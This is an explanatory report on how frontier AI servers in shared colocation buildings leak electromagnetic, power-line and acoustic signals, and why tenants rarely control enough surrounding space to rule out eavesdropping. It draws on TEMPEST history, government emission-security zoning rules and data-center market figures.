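# Electromagnetic, power-line and acoustic leakage from frontier AI systems in shared colocation buildings

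## What do AI servers give off, and what is shared in a colocation building?

Colocation means renting space, power and cooling for servers in a building that another company runs. A laboratory that develops AI models might keep its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for large models) in racks inside a locked metal mesh cage. Another company's racks stand a metre or two away across the aisle, and the laboratory may not know whose they are. The mesh stops people from reaching in, but it was not designed to block the radio waves, magnetic fields, heat, noise and small disturbances on the power lines that the machines on both sides give off.

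An unintended signal of this kind is an emanation. Most emanations are useless to an eavesdropper. The sound of a steady fan, for example, reveals only that a server is on. A compromising emanation is one that could let someone who intercepts it recover protected information. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of compromising emanations and for the protections against them. The name is decades old, but the subject returned to Congress in March 2026, when Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate it. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published their letter with a background memo by the Congressional Research Service. According to the memo, researchers now mostly use the term "side-channel attacks" for attacks that exploit these emanations. A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw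 or radio emission, that reveals something about the computation.

The information an AI laboratory protects includes its model weights, encryption keys, training methods, and the text that users send and receive. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

### How a working server makes a signal

A chip computes by switching transistors, and every switch moves a little electric charge. Engineers approximate the power that this takes as

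P = α · C · V² · f

where C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's circuits, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of that capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. C is a property of the chip. V and f change in steps under the chip's own power management. α follows the work. A large matrix multiplication switches far more circuits than a pause while the chip waits for data, and numbers whose bits keep changing switch slightly more than a run of zeros. The current into the chip therefore rises and falls with the computation, and a changing current produces a changing magnetic field. Wires, circuit-board tracks and even slots in a metal case can then act as small antennas.

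Memory activity adds its own repeating pattern. In AI accelerators, the fastest memory sits in stacks inside the same package as the processor. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes how a language model often has to load its parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so memory traffic tends to repeat with each token. Training follows a slower cycle, in which a great many accelerators compute for a while and then exchange results over the network at the same time.

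Power supplies are the other large source. A processor runs on roughly one volt, so the server's power supplies and voltage regulators step the mains voltage down by switching the current on and off, from tens of thousands to a few million times a second. The switching alone produces a fairly steady tone with little information in it. But the load on the regulator varies with the chip's work, and this variation modulates the tone much as a voice modulates an AM radio carrier.

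Heat and sound change more slowly than electromagnetic and power-line signals and carry less detail. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves as heat, which warms the outgoing air or coolant over seconds or minutes, long after the individual operations are over. Fan speed follows the temperature, and coils and capacitors vibrate faintly as the load on them changes. IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* describes fan noise as an additional low-bandwidth channel that can leak some information about patterns of computation.

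### Through the air and along the metal

Radiated leakage travels through the air, while conducted leakage travels along wires, pipes or other metal. A signal can travel both ways. For example, a radio signal inside a server can couple onto the power cord, run along it and radiate again some distance away.

Much of the public knowledge about how far such signals carry comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history from 1972 that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007. *TEMPEST* gives the range as half a mile or more through free space, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. The evidence for those figures dates back to the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab jumped each time a cipher machine stepped, and found that he could read the message from the jumps. The Army doubted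 that this would work outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers then set up across Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text. In 1951 the CIA reported reading plain text from the same type of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line.

Those distances do not carry over to GPU servers. The old machines handled one character at a time and drove relays that produced large, separate spikes, whereas an accelerator performs billions of small operations in parallel. A finding from the same period about rotor cipher machines is more relevant. The voltage on their power line varied with the number of rotors turning, an effect NSA named power line modulation. A rack of GPUs affects its power supply in a similar way, on a much larger scale.

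Sound was the easiest signal to stop. A piece of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, and the NSA concluded that an eavesdropper generally needed a microphone in the same room as the machine. Tenants in a shared hall are in the same room as each other's machines, although the room is very loud.

### Decibels and the four protections

Engineers express attenuation, the reduction of a signal on its way to a listener, in decibels (dB):

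attenuation in dB = 10 · log₁₀ (power before ÷ power after)

An attenuation of 20 dB leaves one hundredth of the power, and 60 dB leaves one millionth. Because the scale is logarithmic, a designer can calculate the total attenuation by adding the decibels lost to distance, the wall and the metal enclosure.

How quickly a signal weakens with distance depends on the kind of signal. The power of radio waves in open space falls with the square of the distance, a textbook rule that IEEE repeats, so moving ten times as far away weakens the signal by 20 dB. Within about a sixth of a wavelength of a small loop of current, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance and its power with the sixth power, so the same move weakens the signal by 60 dB. A regulator that switches a million times a second produces a signal with a wavelength of 300 metres, so this faster drop applies within about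 50 metres, which covers most or all of a data hall. Empty floor around a tenant's racks therefore helps a lot, but a tenant with a neighbour across the aisle gains little. Long cables don't behave like small loops, and they leak further than this calculation suggests.

There are four classic protections:

- Distance keeps a listener far enough away that the signal is too weak to use.
- Shielding encloses the equipment, or the whole room, in metal, which according to IEEE takes tens of decibels off the outgoing field.
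- Filtering blocks unwanted frequencies on power and signal lines while it lets the supply current or the intended signal through.
- Masking runs many machines at the same time so that their signals bury one another.

Bell Laboratories proposed shielding, filtering and masking in the 1940s and built a shielded and filtered machine. The Signal Corps rejected it because the casing trapped heat, made maintenance very difficult and got in the operators' way. (Sealing a rack of GPUs raises the same problems, with far more heat to remove.) The Army relied on distance instead and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. A later rule required 200 feet in every direction. NSA admits that this figure was arbitrary and was the largest zone most stations could reasonably control. The government now uses the term inspectable space for the three-dimensional space around equipment where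 interception is impractical or where there is legal authority to find and remove an interception device.

The memo from Senator Wyden's office suggests that cloud computing provides some of these protections as a side benefit, since data centers run many machines at once and stand behind fences and walls. This is a fair point about an eavesdropper in the street, but a weaker one about someone already inside the building. Running many machines at once also masks signals less well on large AI jobs. The 1950s rule called for at least ten teletypewriters operating at once, and their different messages interfered with each other, which made them hard to pick out. Thousands of accelerators working on one training run tend to speed up and pause together, so the changes in their power draw add up.

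### From the utility feed to the rack

Electricity reaches a large data center at thousands or tens of thousands of volts. Transformers step it down, and switchgear passes it to the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), banks of batteries and converters that carry the load for the seconds or minutes until diesel generators start. From the UPS, power runs to distribution units in or beside the data hall, then through cables or busways to the racks. A busway is a long enclosed set of metal bars, usually above the racks, where electricians can plug in a tap for each rack that needs one. Inside the rack, a power strip feeds the servers. Tenants may share any stage upstream of their own taps. If two tenants share a busway, distribution unit or UPS, a continuous electrical path joins their equipment, and a large swing in one tenant's current can slightly disturb the voltage the other receives.

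Cooling is distributed through a similar tree. Chillers or cooling towers serve the whole building. Pumps send water through pipes to air handlers or, for many AI racks, to units that circulate liquid through the servers. Data cables run in trays above the aisles and between floors in risers, which are vertical shafts that may also carry pipes. Many of the cables end in the meet-me room, which NPSA, the UK's protective security authority, describes as the area where telecommunications companies physically connect their networks.

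Ownership varies with the lease, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Part of the building | Usual owner | Who goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed and main transformers | Utility or landlord | Utility crews, landlord's electricians |
| Generators, switchgear, UPS | Landlord | Landlord's staff, manufacturers' service engineers |
| Distribution units and busways | Landlord | Electricians, sometimes inside a tenant's enclosure |
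| Chillers, pipes, air handlers | Landlord | Mechanical contractors |
| Risers and cable trays | Landlord | Cabling contractors for any tenant or carrier |
| Meet-me room | Landlord; carriers own their equipment | Landlord's staff, carriers' technicians |
| Aisles of a shared hall | Landlord | Every tenant of the hall, with visitors and contractors |
| Racks and servers in a cage | Tenant or its supplier | Tenant's staff, approved contractors, the landlord in an emergency |

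UK guidance is similar. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* makes the operator responsible for the perimeter, the site and the building, and adds that operators may refuse to let customers view the meet-me room's security arrangements. *The data hall*, by NPSA's predecessor CPNI, tells customers to treat the limit of the area they control as their perimeter, and warns that in a shared hall people they don't know could get close to their equipment. The people with the widest access often don't work for the landlord, because outside service providers frequently manage the infrastructure, as NPSA notes in its advice on cyber risk.

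### Four forms of tenancy

Operators rent out space ranging from a single cabinet to a suite, according to *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (Poole, 2013), a glossary for the operator Equinix. Companies use these terms loosely, so what one calls a suite another may call a hall. Four arrangements matter for leakage.

- A cage is a locked enclosure, usually of metal mesh, around one customer's racks in a shared hall. The neighbours may be an arm's length from the mesh.
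- A caged suite is a larger single-customer enclosure in a shared hall, sometimes with solid walls. It gives the tenant more room to set racks back from the boundary.
- A private hall is a whole data hall that one customer rents in a building with other customers. The neighbours move behind a wall or a floor slab, but the UPS, chillers, risers and meet-me room may still serve everyone.
- A dedicated building has one customer, which may own it or lease it. If it leases, a landlord may still run the plant and send in the contractors.

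All four concern physical co-tenancy, in which companies keep separate machines in one building. Cloud customers can also share a single server, which software divides among them using virtual machines or containers. Guo and Tomlinson discuss the risk that one customer's program breaks out of its container and reaches the host or a neighbour's memory. Software isolation addresses that risk but does not block magnetic fields. The same NIST draft leaves the building and its power and cooling management systems to a separate effort. A laboratory can face both the software and physical risks if its cloud supplier is a tenant in another company's building.

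### The adversary

Renting space in a colocation building gives an eavesdropper a place to put a receiver and time to pick up leakage. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that a Chinese company could rent the rack next to an American laboratory's, and note that landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor. A state could also rent through a front company whose papers show no connection to it, or recruit a technician. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, and that one with regular access could plant a device near the target or replace a component. They cite no case of anyone eavesdropping on an AI laboratory this way, so their argument is only that the opportunity exists.

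However, it can remain unclear for some time who backs a large tenant and who its customers are. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that a unit of the Singaporean company Megaspeed had rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, a large amount for any building. The landlord moved to end the contracts only after the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. The allegation, that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, is unrelated to emanations.

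RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which can be used to choose how capable an adversary to plan for. Level 4 should stop most of the standard operations that leading state-backed groups can run more than 100 times a year. At Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest, a system's owner could make a plausible case that it would stop most of the few operations that the most capable states care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that covers much more than emanations, describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its list of attack routes includes insiders and side channels.

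It is less clear whether a state at that level would use side channels. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about side channels than about most other attacks, and more about the most capable attackers than about ordinary ones. RAND nevertheless advises against leaving physical defences weak, because strong software defences do not make up for them. It also warns that the price of an attack can be misleading, because an intelligence service that already has the receivers and methods pays only the extra cost of one more target.

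In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models, and argues that developers could build one now with proven technology. The site would be purpose-built, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

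## How much frontier AI work runs in buildings with other tenants?

AI companies often publish how much power their sites use, and sometimes whether they own or rent them, but they rarely name the other tenants. Outsiders can therefore only estimate how much frontier AI work runs in shared buildings. Documents from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the share is low for the largest training runs, which tend to take place on campuses with one customer. The share is probably higher for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), because some inference takes place in smaller buildings near cities.

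Property firms may count a campus as colocation even when one company rents all of it and has no neighbours. Most market statistics are therefore a poor guide to whether a company shares its building with other tenants.

### Colocation's share of computing

Shah and Feldman say colocation sites make up over 90 percent of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They cite no source in the text for either figure and do not define "public data center." The term probably means a site that sells space or services to outside customers, which would exclude the buildings that companies such as Google and Meta run for themselves.

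The two percentages are consistent because the first is a share of buildings and the second is a share of computing. Colocation sites can outnumber company-owned ones and still hold much less hardware if they are much smaller.

Electrical power, used as a stand-in for computing, gives a rough check on the second figure. *Data Centres* (2026), a forecast by the property consultancy Knight Frank, puts the world's live capacity at about 60 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and 74 GW in 2026, counting colocation and company-owned sites together. A fifth of the 2026 total is about 15 GW. But the property services firm CBRE (2026) counted 10.9 GW of wholesale space, which landlords let in large blocks, in the main North American markets alone. Adding the smaller markets, Europe and Asia would very likely take the total past 15 GW. A fifth therefore seems low if colocation includes every rented hall and building,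 and more plausible if it means only buildings that several customers share.

Neither figure separates AI from other computing. The one-fifth figure for world capacity also covers computing for bank records, company email and video streaming, so the share for frontier models could be well above or below that.

### Training campuses and city sites

Much of the data center capacity now under construction will be in buildings with a single customer. GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026) reports that the property firm JLL counted more than 35 GW under construction across North America. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, will own and occupy about 40 percent of it, up from 20 percent in the 2010s. Tenants have already leased most of the rest.

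Some of those leases cover whole campuses. CBRE lists a 430-megawatt (MW) campus in Sullivan County, Indiana, leased entirely by Fluidstack, and another in Saline Township, Michigan, leased by Oracle. Fluidstack is a GPU cloud, a company that rents out GPU servers (the property industry calls these companies neoclouds). CBRE does not name the AI developers whose models will run at either site.

A GPU cloud that is the only tenant on a campus can still place several customers' servers in the same hall. These customers usually pose less of a leakage risk than ordinary colocation tenants, because they use their servers over the network and have little reason to enter the building or install their own equipment.

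Training can go wherever there is enough power, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Most of the new construction is accordingly far from the old hubs. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, puts 77 percent of the North American pipeline in what JLL calls frontier markets, meaning newer regions such as West Texas. (The name has nothing to do with frontier AI.)

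Users notice delays in inference, which is a reason to run some of it near them. CoreWeave, a large American GPU cloud, uses smaller sites near customers for inference and larger ones for training, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. CBRE expects demand to shift toward sites of 25 to 75 MW for inference and business AI, and reports growing interest in sites of 2 to 20 MW inside cities. A customer that needs only a few megawatts is more likely to take part of a building than to have a new one built.

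A small site can hold material as sensitive as a large site does, because any site that answers requests needs a full copy of the model's weights. The division between training and inference sites also isn't fixed. CoreWeave says its customers can switch the same capacity between the two uses as their needs change.

### What the GPU clouds disclose

Many AI laboratories use CoreWeave. In the letter that opens the annual report, its chief executive claims nine of the ten leading model providers as customers, without naming them. At the end of 2025 the company ran 43 data centers with more than 850 MW of active power, an average of about 20 MW each. Two years earlier it had 10 sites that averaged 7 MW. The 20 MW average is far below the size of the new campuses and well within the range of buildings that several tenants share, but site sizes vary widely because CoreWeave designed many of them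 to grow to tens or hundreds of megawatts.

CoreWeave tells investors in a filing that it leases or licenses its existing data center space and does not control the operation of those facilities. It says its control of equipment such as generators and fuel tanks depends on the lease and the "number of tenants involved". This implies that CoreWeave shares at least some of its buildings, but lawyers draft risk warnings broadly, so the phrase doesn't show how common sharing is. The filing's property list gives countries but not landlords, addresses or co-tenants.

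CoreWeave has started to develop buildings itself, beginning with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but it still rents from others. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 GW of active power in its results for the third quarter of 2026, double the amount at the start of the year, and more than 4.6 GW under contract from a wider range of providers. It listed OpenAI and Cohere among the customers that expanded their business with it. The list does not show which buildings these customers' models run in, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI shares a building with other tenants.

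Some of the contracted power is in Indonesia. Shah and Feldman single out Southeast Asia as a region where American companies compete for space with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The power figures don't show whether CoreWeave will share a building with any of them.

The GPU cloud Nebius is moving toward ownership faster. Its data center in Mäntsälä, Finland, was the only facility it owned that operated throughout 2025. Any other capacity that year was in another company's building or in a site that opened partway through the year. In May 2026, Nebius broke ground on a multi-building campus on about 400 acres in Independence, Missouri (Nebius, 2026). With its first-quarter results, it also announced land and up to 1.2 GW of power for a site it will own in Pennsylvania (Nebius, 2026).

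Companies that own huge data centers also rent from GPU clouds. Meta has agreed to buy up to $27 billion of capacity from Nebius over five years, and Microsoft is another large customer, according to S&P Global (2026). So even if a developer owns most of its data centers, we can't assume a particular model runs in one of them. We also can't tell from a contract's value which building the rented capacity is in.

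### Scarcity

A tenant that wants to avoid neighbours has very little space to move to. CBRE put vacancy in the primary North American markets at 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, a record low that left about 150 MW empty out of 10.9 GW. Tenants had already committed to 80.4 percent of the capacity under construction, up from 74.3 percent a year earlier, and the rest equalled roughly six months of demand.

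Northern Virginia, the largest market, is even tighter. CBRE (2026) found a vacancy rate of 0.24 percent there, with 10.8 MW available in total. That would power about 108 racks of GPUs if each drew 100 kW. Companies were struggling to find even 5 to 10 MW of adjoining space, including in planned buildings.

The shortage is less severe elsewhere. CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can't Keep Up with Demand* (2026) gives a worldwide vacancy rate of 6.7 percent for the first quarter. Shah and Feldman's description of vacancies as "near zero" fits the American hubs much better than the world as a whole.

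When data center space is scarce, companies end up sharing buildings mainly because of timing. A company that can plan far ahead can sign for a whole building before construction finishes. Channel Dive (2026) reports that CBRE's head of data center research for the Americas advises clients to start looking three years early and to be flexible about location. A laboratory that needs more inference capacity this year has to choose from what is left, which is often a small block in an occupied building. If it turns the block down because of an unknown neighbour, another tenant will probably take it.

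The densest GPU racks need liquid cooling, which further limits where they can go. CBRE says that converting an air-cooled data center can delay a tenant by more than six months, so a shared hall that already has liquid cooling may be more attractive than an empty one without it. Younger AI companies and GPU clouds also have fewer landlords to choose from because of their credit, since some landlords now serve only the world's largest technology companies, according to CBRE's midyear outlook (2026).

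Cloud providers can also run out of space. According to TechInformed (2025), Nebius told shareholders in November 2025 that its available capacity had limited the size of an earlier contract with Meta. A supplier that short of capacity can offer a customer little choice of buildings.

When a tenant puts modern GPU racks in an older hall, a few racks can use up all the power and leave much of the floor empty. The empty floor could help against leakage by keeping neighbours further away, but the tenant can count on it only if it controls the floor or the landlord agrees to keep it clear.

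The other tenants are mostly ordinary businesses. GlobeSt reports that JLL attributes about 65 percent of demand to hyperscalers and 27 percent to companies in fields such as finance, media and healthcare. Few of them would want to pick up an AI laboratory's signals, but a front company would try to look like one of them.

### Who signs the lease

A laboratory that uses a GPU cloud typically depends on at least two contracts. In the first, the laboratory buys computing capacity from the cloud provider. CoreWeave's larger customers commit to a fixed amount for about five years on average, and pay for it whether or not they use it. In the second contract, the provider rents space and power from a landlord. The laboratory is not a party to that lease, so any rights the lease gives over the building belong to the provider.

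Problems at a data center provider still affect companies further down the chain. In November 2025, CoreWeave announced that a provider was late in delivering several sites, and CoreWeave's customers could do nothing about it directly. CoreWeave also reviews its landlords' security measures and requires the landlords to comply with recognised security standards, but it warns investors that it cannot ensure the measures will be sufficient. A laboratory further down the chain has to rely on that review or negotiate for one of its own.

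The chain can also be longer. Several hyperscalers that compete with CoreWeave are also its customers, and Microsoft buys from Nebius. A laboratory that buys capacity from a hyperscaler could therefore end up using a GPU cloud's machines in a building owned by a fourth company, and might have no contact with the landlord.

Shah and Feldman recommend that companies handling frontier AI systems, at a minimum, know who their neighbours are. A laboratory without a lease has to find this out through its supplier, and how much it learns will depend largely on its bargaining power. CoreWeave told shareholders that no single customer accounted for more than 35 percent of its revenue backlog at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier. A customer anywhere near that size could insist on a building to itself, or at least on a list of the other tenants. A small developer that rents GPUs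 on demand would find it much harder to get either.

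## Why can a tenant rarely claim inspectable space?

A laboratory usually can't control what its neighbours put in their racks, even if it learns their names. Government rules on emanations are written for nearly the opposite situation, in which an agency that handles secrets often controls the land around its equipment, such as a fenced base, and can keep listeners away. The more of this inspectable space an agency has, the fewer other protections it needs.

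### The official definition

The official US definition comes from CNSSI 4009, a glossary for national security systems, and appears in NIST's online glossary entry *inspectable space*. A space qualifies if TEMPEST exploitation, which means intercepting and using compromising emanations, "is not considered practical" there, or if someone has "legal authority to identify and remove" a potential exploitation, such as a hidden receiver.

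Inspectable space extends above, below and around a system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual for staff who check military sites. A tenant upstairs therefore matters as well as one across the aisle.

An organisation can count space as inspectable without owning it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), which covers rooms for highly sensitive government programmes, lists several examples. A car park can count if the organisation owns it or inspects it at random every day. So can a public road where nobody may park, thick woodland that vehicles can't easily enter, and any area that US security staff can enter unannounced at any hour. The road and the woodland count because a listener would find it hard to stay there unnoticed.

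Older US glossaries used the term "accessible space" for an area whose user knows about everyone who enters and leaves. A tenant may know this about its own cage but not the rest of the hall.

### Is it impractical to listen from the next cage?

The Air Force manual explains "not practical" with the example of a spymaster deciding whether to send a spy with three to five years of experience onto a military base to set up expensive but ordinary instruments, including receivers, an oscilloscope and recorders. The U.S. Air Force considers this extremely unlikely unless the information is vital and there is no other way to get it. The inspectable space is the area where the risk of discovery is high enough to deter an adversary, even though an attack is still physically possible.

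That risk is much lower in a colocation hall. A spy whose employer rents a rack there gets a badge, power, cooling and an internet connection, and has an ordinary reason to bring in electronic equipment. A receiver inside a server case, behind a locked door, can record for months with nobody present. Guards and cameras at the entrance protect well against intruders, but this person is a customer with permission to enter.

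Renting a rack leaves a trail of contracts, payments and identity checks, which might deter a state that wants to hide its involvement, though a front company or a bribed technician would reduce that risk. The other machines in a hall might also mask the laboratory's signals so thoroughly that a neighbour could recover nothing useful, which would make interception there impractical. But this depends on the hall and the equipment, so the tenant would have to take measurements to show it.

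Someone also has to decide what is practical. In the Air Force, local security staff draw the boundary on a map, and a government employee certified in TEMPEST approves it. A laboratory that does no classified work has no such official and must decide for itself.

### An example building

Suppose a laboratory rents a cage 12 metres wide and 20 metres long on the ground floor of a two-storey building. Its outer racks stand against the mesh. Another company's racks run along one of the long sides, across an aisle 1.2 metres wide. A third company rents the hall upstairs, where the nearest racks are 5 metres above the laboratory's. A riser just beyond one short end of the cage carries cables for all three companies.

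The laboratory's inspectable space covers at most the 12 by 20 metre floor area inside the mesh. The aisle doesn't count, because anyone with access to the hall can stand there. The space ends at the ceiling, or lower if the landlord's pipes and cable trays run above the cage.

Government schemes often use boundaries of 20 and 100 metres. A simple formula compares the signal that reaches a neighbour with the signal that would reach a listener at one of those boundaries, with nothing in between:

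neighbour's advantage in dB = 20 · log₁₀ (boundary distance ÷ neighbour's distance)

The factor is 20 rather than 10 because radio power falls with the square of the distance.

| Position of the receiver | Distance to the laboratory's rack | Advantage over a listener at 20 m | Advantage over a listener at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metre away, for reference | 1 m | 26 dB | 40 dB |
| Neighbour's rack across the aisle | 1.2 m | 24 dB | 38 dB |
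| Tenant upstairs | 5 m | 12 dB | 26 dB |
| Neighbour's rack, if the server is in the middle of the cage | 7.2 m | 9 dB | 23 dB |

The neighbour across the aisle has a 24 dB advantage over a listener 20 metres away, which means the neighbour receives about 280 times as much power. The tenant upstairs receives 16 times as much as that listener, ignoring any loss through the floor.

The laboratory can move its most sensitive servers to the middle of the cage, which would weaken the signal reaching the neighbour across the aisle by about 16 dB. But the cage is 12 metres wide, so no server can be more than 6 metres from the nearest side. To keep 20 metres clear around every rack, the laboratory would need a floor of 52 by 60 metres, 13 times the area of the cage. There would still be a tenant 5 metres overhead.

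The formula doesn't apply to the riser, because a signal can travel much further along a cable or pipe there than through the air.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula is least reliable close to the source, where the neighbours are. It assumes that the receiver is in the far field, where a radio wave has fully formed and spreads out normally. Across most data halls, the magnetic field from a voltage regulator falls with the cube of the distance instead, so the advantage of a neighbour at 1.2 metres over a listener at 20 metres is 60 · log₁₀ (20 ÷ 1.2), or about 73 dB rather than 24 dB. The table therefore greatly understates the neighbour's advantage for slow magnetic signals.

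At higher frequencies, the far field begins nearer to the source. DARC, Germany's amateur radio club, puts the start at about four wavelengths for common wire antennas, and notes that it also depends on the antenna's type and surroundings. At 350 megahertz (MHz), four wavelengths is 3.4 metres. If a cable in one of the laboratory's racks behaves like such an antenna, the formula could be wrong for the neighbour across the aisle but roughly right for the tenant upstairs.

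A long row of racks causes the opposite error. A receiver 1.2 metres away mostly picks up the nearest rack. At 20 metres, many racks are at similar distances, and their signals can add up if they all work in step. The combined signal then weakens more slowly with distance than the formula predicts, so the neighbour's advantage is smaller.

Reflections also make signal strength uneven. In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, a proposal for public test standards, Kuhn notes that the strength of some radio signals can vary by up to 20 dB within a metre inside a building, almost as much as the calculated difference between 1.2 and 20 metres. An eavesdropper with a rack can try several antenna positions and keep the best one, which a tester who measures at a single point may miss.

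Experts also disagree about how much a floor or wall weakens a signal. The U.S. Air Force credits a concrete floor poured on a steel pan with about 20 dB of attenuation, while an office model that Kuhn cites gives 9 dB for one floor at 900 MHz. According to *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* from BSI, Germany's information security agency, only metal shields efficiently, and concrete and masonry are no significant obstacle.

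The choice of figure matters a great deal for the tenant upstairs, who would receive 12 dB more than a listener at 20 metres if the floor blocked nothing. With the 9 dB figure, the tenant still receives 3 dB more than that listener. With the Air Force figure, the tenant receives 8 dB less.

The Air Force numbers look rough, since the manual gives 20 dB for six inches of reinforced concrete but only 12 dB for an eight-inch wall of the same material. It also puts its distance zones 16 dB apart, although the formula gives 14 dB between 20 and 100 metres. Kuhn suggests that a protection standard should allow only about 5 dB for a building, the typical effect of one or two walls, because buildings vary so much. A tenant who wants to assume more would have to measure the floor in question.

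Distance and walls are also only part of what determines whether an eavesdropper can read a signal. Kuhn's formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the wanted signal with the background, can be written in decibels as

signal-to-noise ratio = emitted signal + antenna gain + processing gain − distance loss − wall loss − background noise − receiver noise

Antenna gain comes from receiving mainly from one direction. Kuhn calculates that a group of six television-style antennas, measuring about 1.3 by 1.1 by 0.4 metres, would add about 16 dB at 350 MHz. This is more than the signal loses between 20 and 100 metres, and the group would fit in a small cage. Processing gain comes from averaging a signal that repeats. A hundred repetitions add 20 dB if the eavesdropper can align them exactly. A tenant with a permanent rack has time to collect them, although GPU work may not repeat as neatly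 as the video signals Kuhn studied.

The decibels in the table therefore show how much stronger the signal reaching a neighbour would be, but not whether the neighbour could learn anything from it. A laboratory can't look up a safe level either. Kuhn reports that requests under the Freedom of Information Act produced only excerpts of the US test standards, without the limits.

### Published zones

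Government schemes match equipment to the space around it, so a machine that emits less can stand closer to the boundary. NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the US committee then responsible for the subject, sorts facilities into those with less than 20 metres of inspectable space, 20 to 100 metres, and more than 100 metres. The Air Force uses the same distances. Germany adds a threshold at 1,000 metres, according to BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*.

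NATO's strictest equipment standard, Level A, assumes an attacker about a metre away or in a neighbouring room, according to the engineering site Test & Measurement Tips. This fits the example cage well. Level A protects against such close attackers through equipment with very low emissions, which BSI says is noticeably more expensive.

| Scheme | Distances | Treatment of close neighbours |
|---|---|---|
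| NSTISS | Under 20 m; 20 to 100 m; over 100 m | Extra precautions may be necessary under 8 m or with a common wall |
| U.S. Air Force | Under 20 m; 20 to 100 m; over 100 m | A suitable concrete floor or ceiling moves the site up one zone in that direction |
| BSI | Over 8 to 20 m; over 20 to 100 m; over 100 to 1,000 m; over 1,000 m | BSI decides case by case under 8 m |
| NATO levels, as given by Test & Measurement Tips | 1 m or the next room; 20 m; 100 m | Level A equipment |

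An ordinary GPU server holding classified information would rate poorly under any of these schemes. The 1995 US guidance puts untested commercial equipment in the same group as the noisiest tested equipment. It warns that such equipment may create TEMPEST hazards in a facility with less than 100 metres of inspectable space, and calls for a government specialist to review the installation.

The German rules lead to a similar result. BSI says that many unmodified commercial devices already meet the standard for its least demanding class, Zone 3. A Zone 3 device may process material up to the German equivalent of Confidential if the boundary is more than 100 metres away, and up to Secret if it is more than 1,000 metres away. Every device must first pass an emission test. A neighbour across the aisle has a 58 dB advantage over someone at a boundary 1,000 metres away.

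The 8-metre limit matters most for a cage. BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* describes a site as particularly high-risk if its controlled area doesn't extend at least 8 metres from the device in every direction. No rack in the example cage can meet this requirement, because the nearest side of the cage is at most 6 metres away and the tenant upstairs is 5 metres away.

A private hall may be big enough to leave 8 metres of floor around its racks, but the tenant still can't inspect the space above the ceiling if another company rents it. That makes the hall a common wall facility under the US definition, which covers any facility that shares a wall, floor or ceiling with areas its user can't inspect. The U.S. Department of Defense says such facilities may need additional protection when the neighbour isn't part of the government, and it reviews each site to decide the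 details. By contrast, most facilities on military bases inside the United States need only the standard separation between equipment that handles secrets and equipment that doesn't.

AI laboratories don't have to follow these schemes unless a contract or a government customer requires it. Model weights also differ from the documents and messages the schemes were meant to protect. The distances are still a useful guide to how much room governments want when they rely on space for protection.

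### Legal authority next door

If a laboratory can't show that interception is impractical, it could still claim inspectable space by having the legal authority to find and remove a device. US documents differ slightly on this authority, with the current glossary requiring authority to identify "and" remove a device, the Air Force manual using "or", and the 1995 guidance using "and/or". A right to search a neighbour's cage might be enough under the looser wording, but under the current glossary the laboratory would also need the right to remove the device.

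For sites in other countries, the Air Force manual says an area can count as inspectable space only if US staff can enter it with less than one hour's notice. An hour is probably too short for someone to learn of a visit, dismantle a receiver and leave.

Governments can also act against neighbours outside their own land. Shah and Feldman recount that in 2024, US officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared surveillance. A private tenant has no comparable power. It can call the police or ask a court for an order, but either would normally want some evidence first, and a receiver that only listens leaves very little.

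A tenant's rights therefore come almost entirely from its contract with the landlord. This may be a lease, which normally gives the tenant exclusive possession of a defined space, or a licence, which gives only permission to use it. Contracts vary, and large tenants negotiate their own, but five kinds of clause matter most.

A tenant with exclusive use of a cage can search it and remove anything that doesn't belong there, but that right normally stops at the mesh. The neighbour probably has the same right over its own cage and so can refuse to let the tenant in.

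Landlords usually keep a right to enter for repairs, safety checks and emergencies. The laboratory can ask for notice and an escort, and can search the area after each visit. Without these safeguards, it is doubtful that even the space inside the mesh counts as inspectable, because people the laboratory didn't choose can be alone with its equipment. The U.S. Air Force tells its staff to examine this kind of access, including access by cleaners and by people who maintain power and telephone lines.

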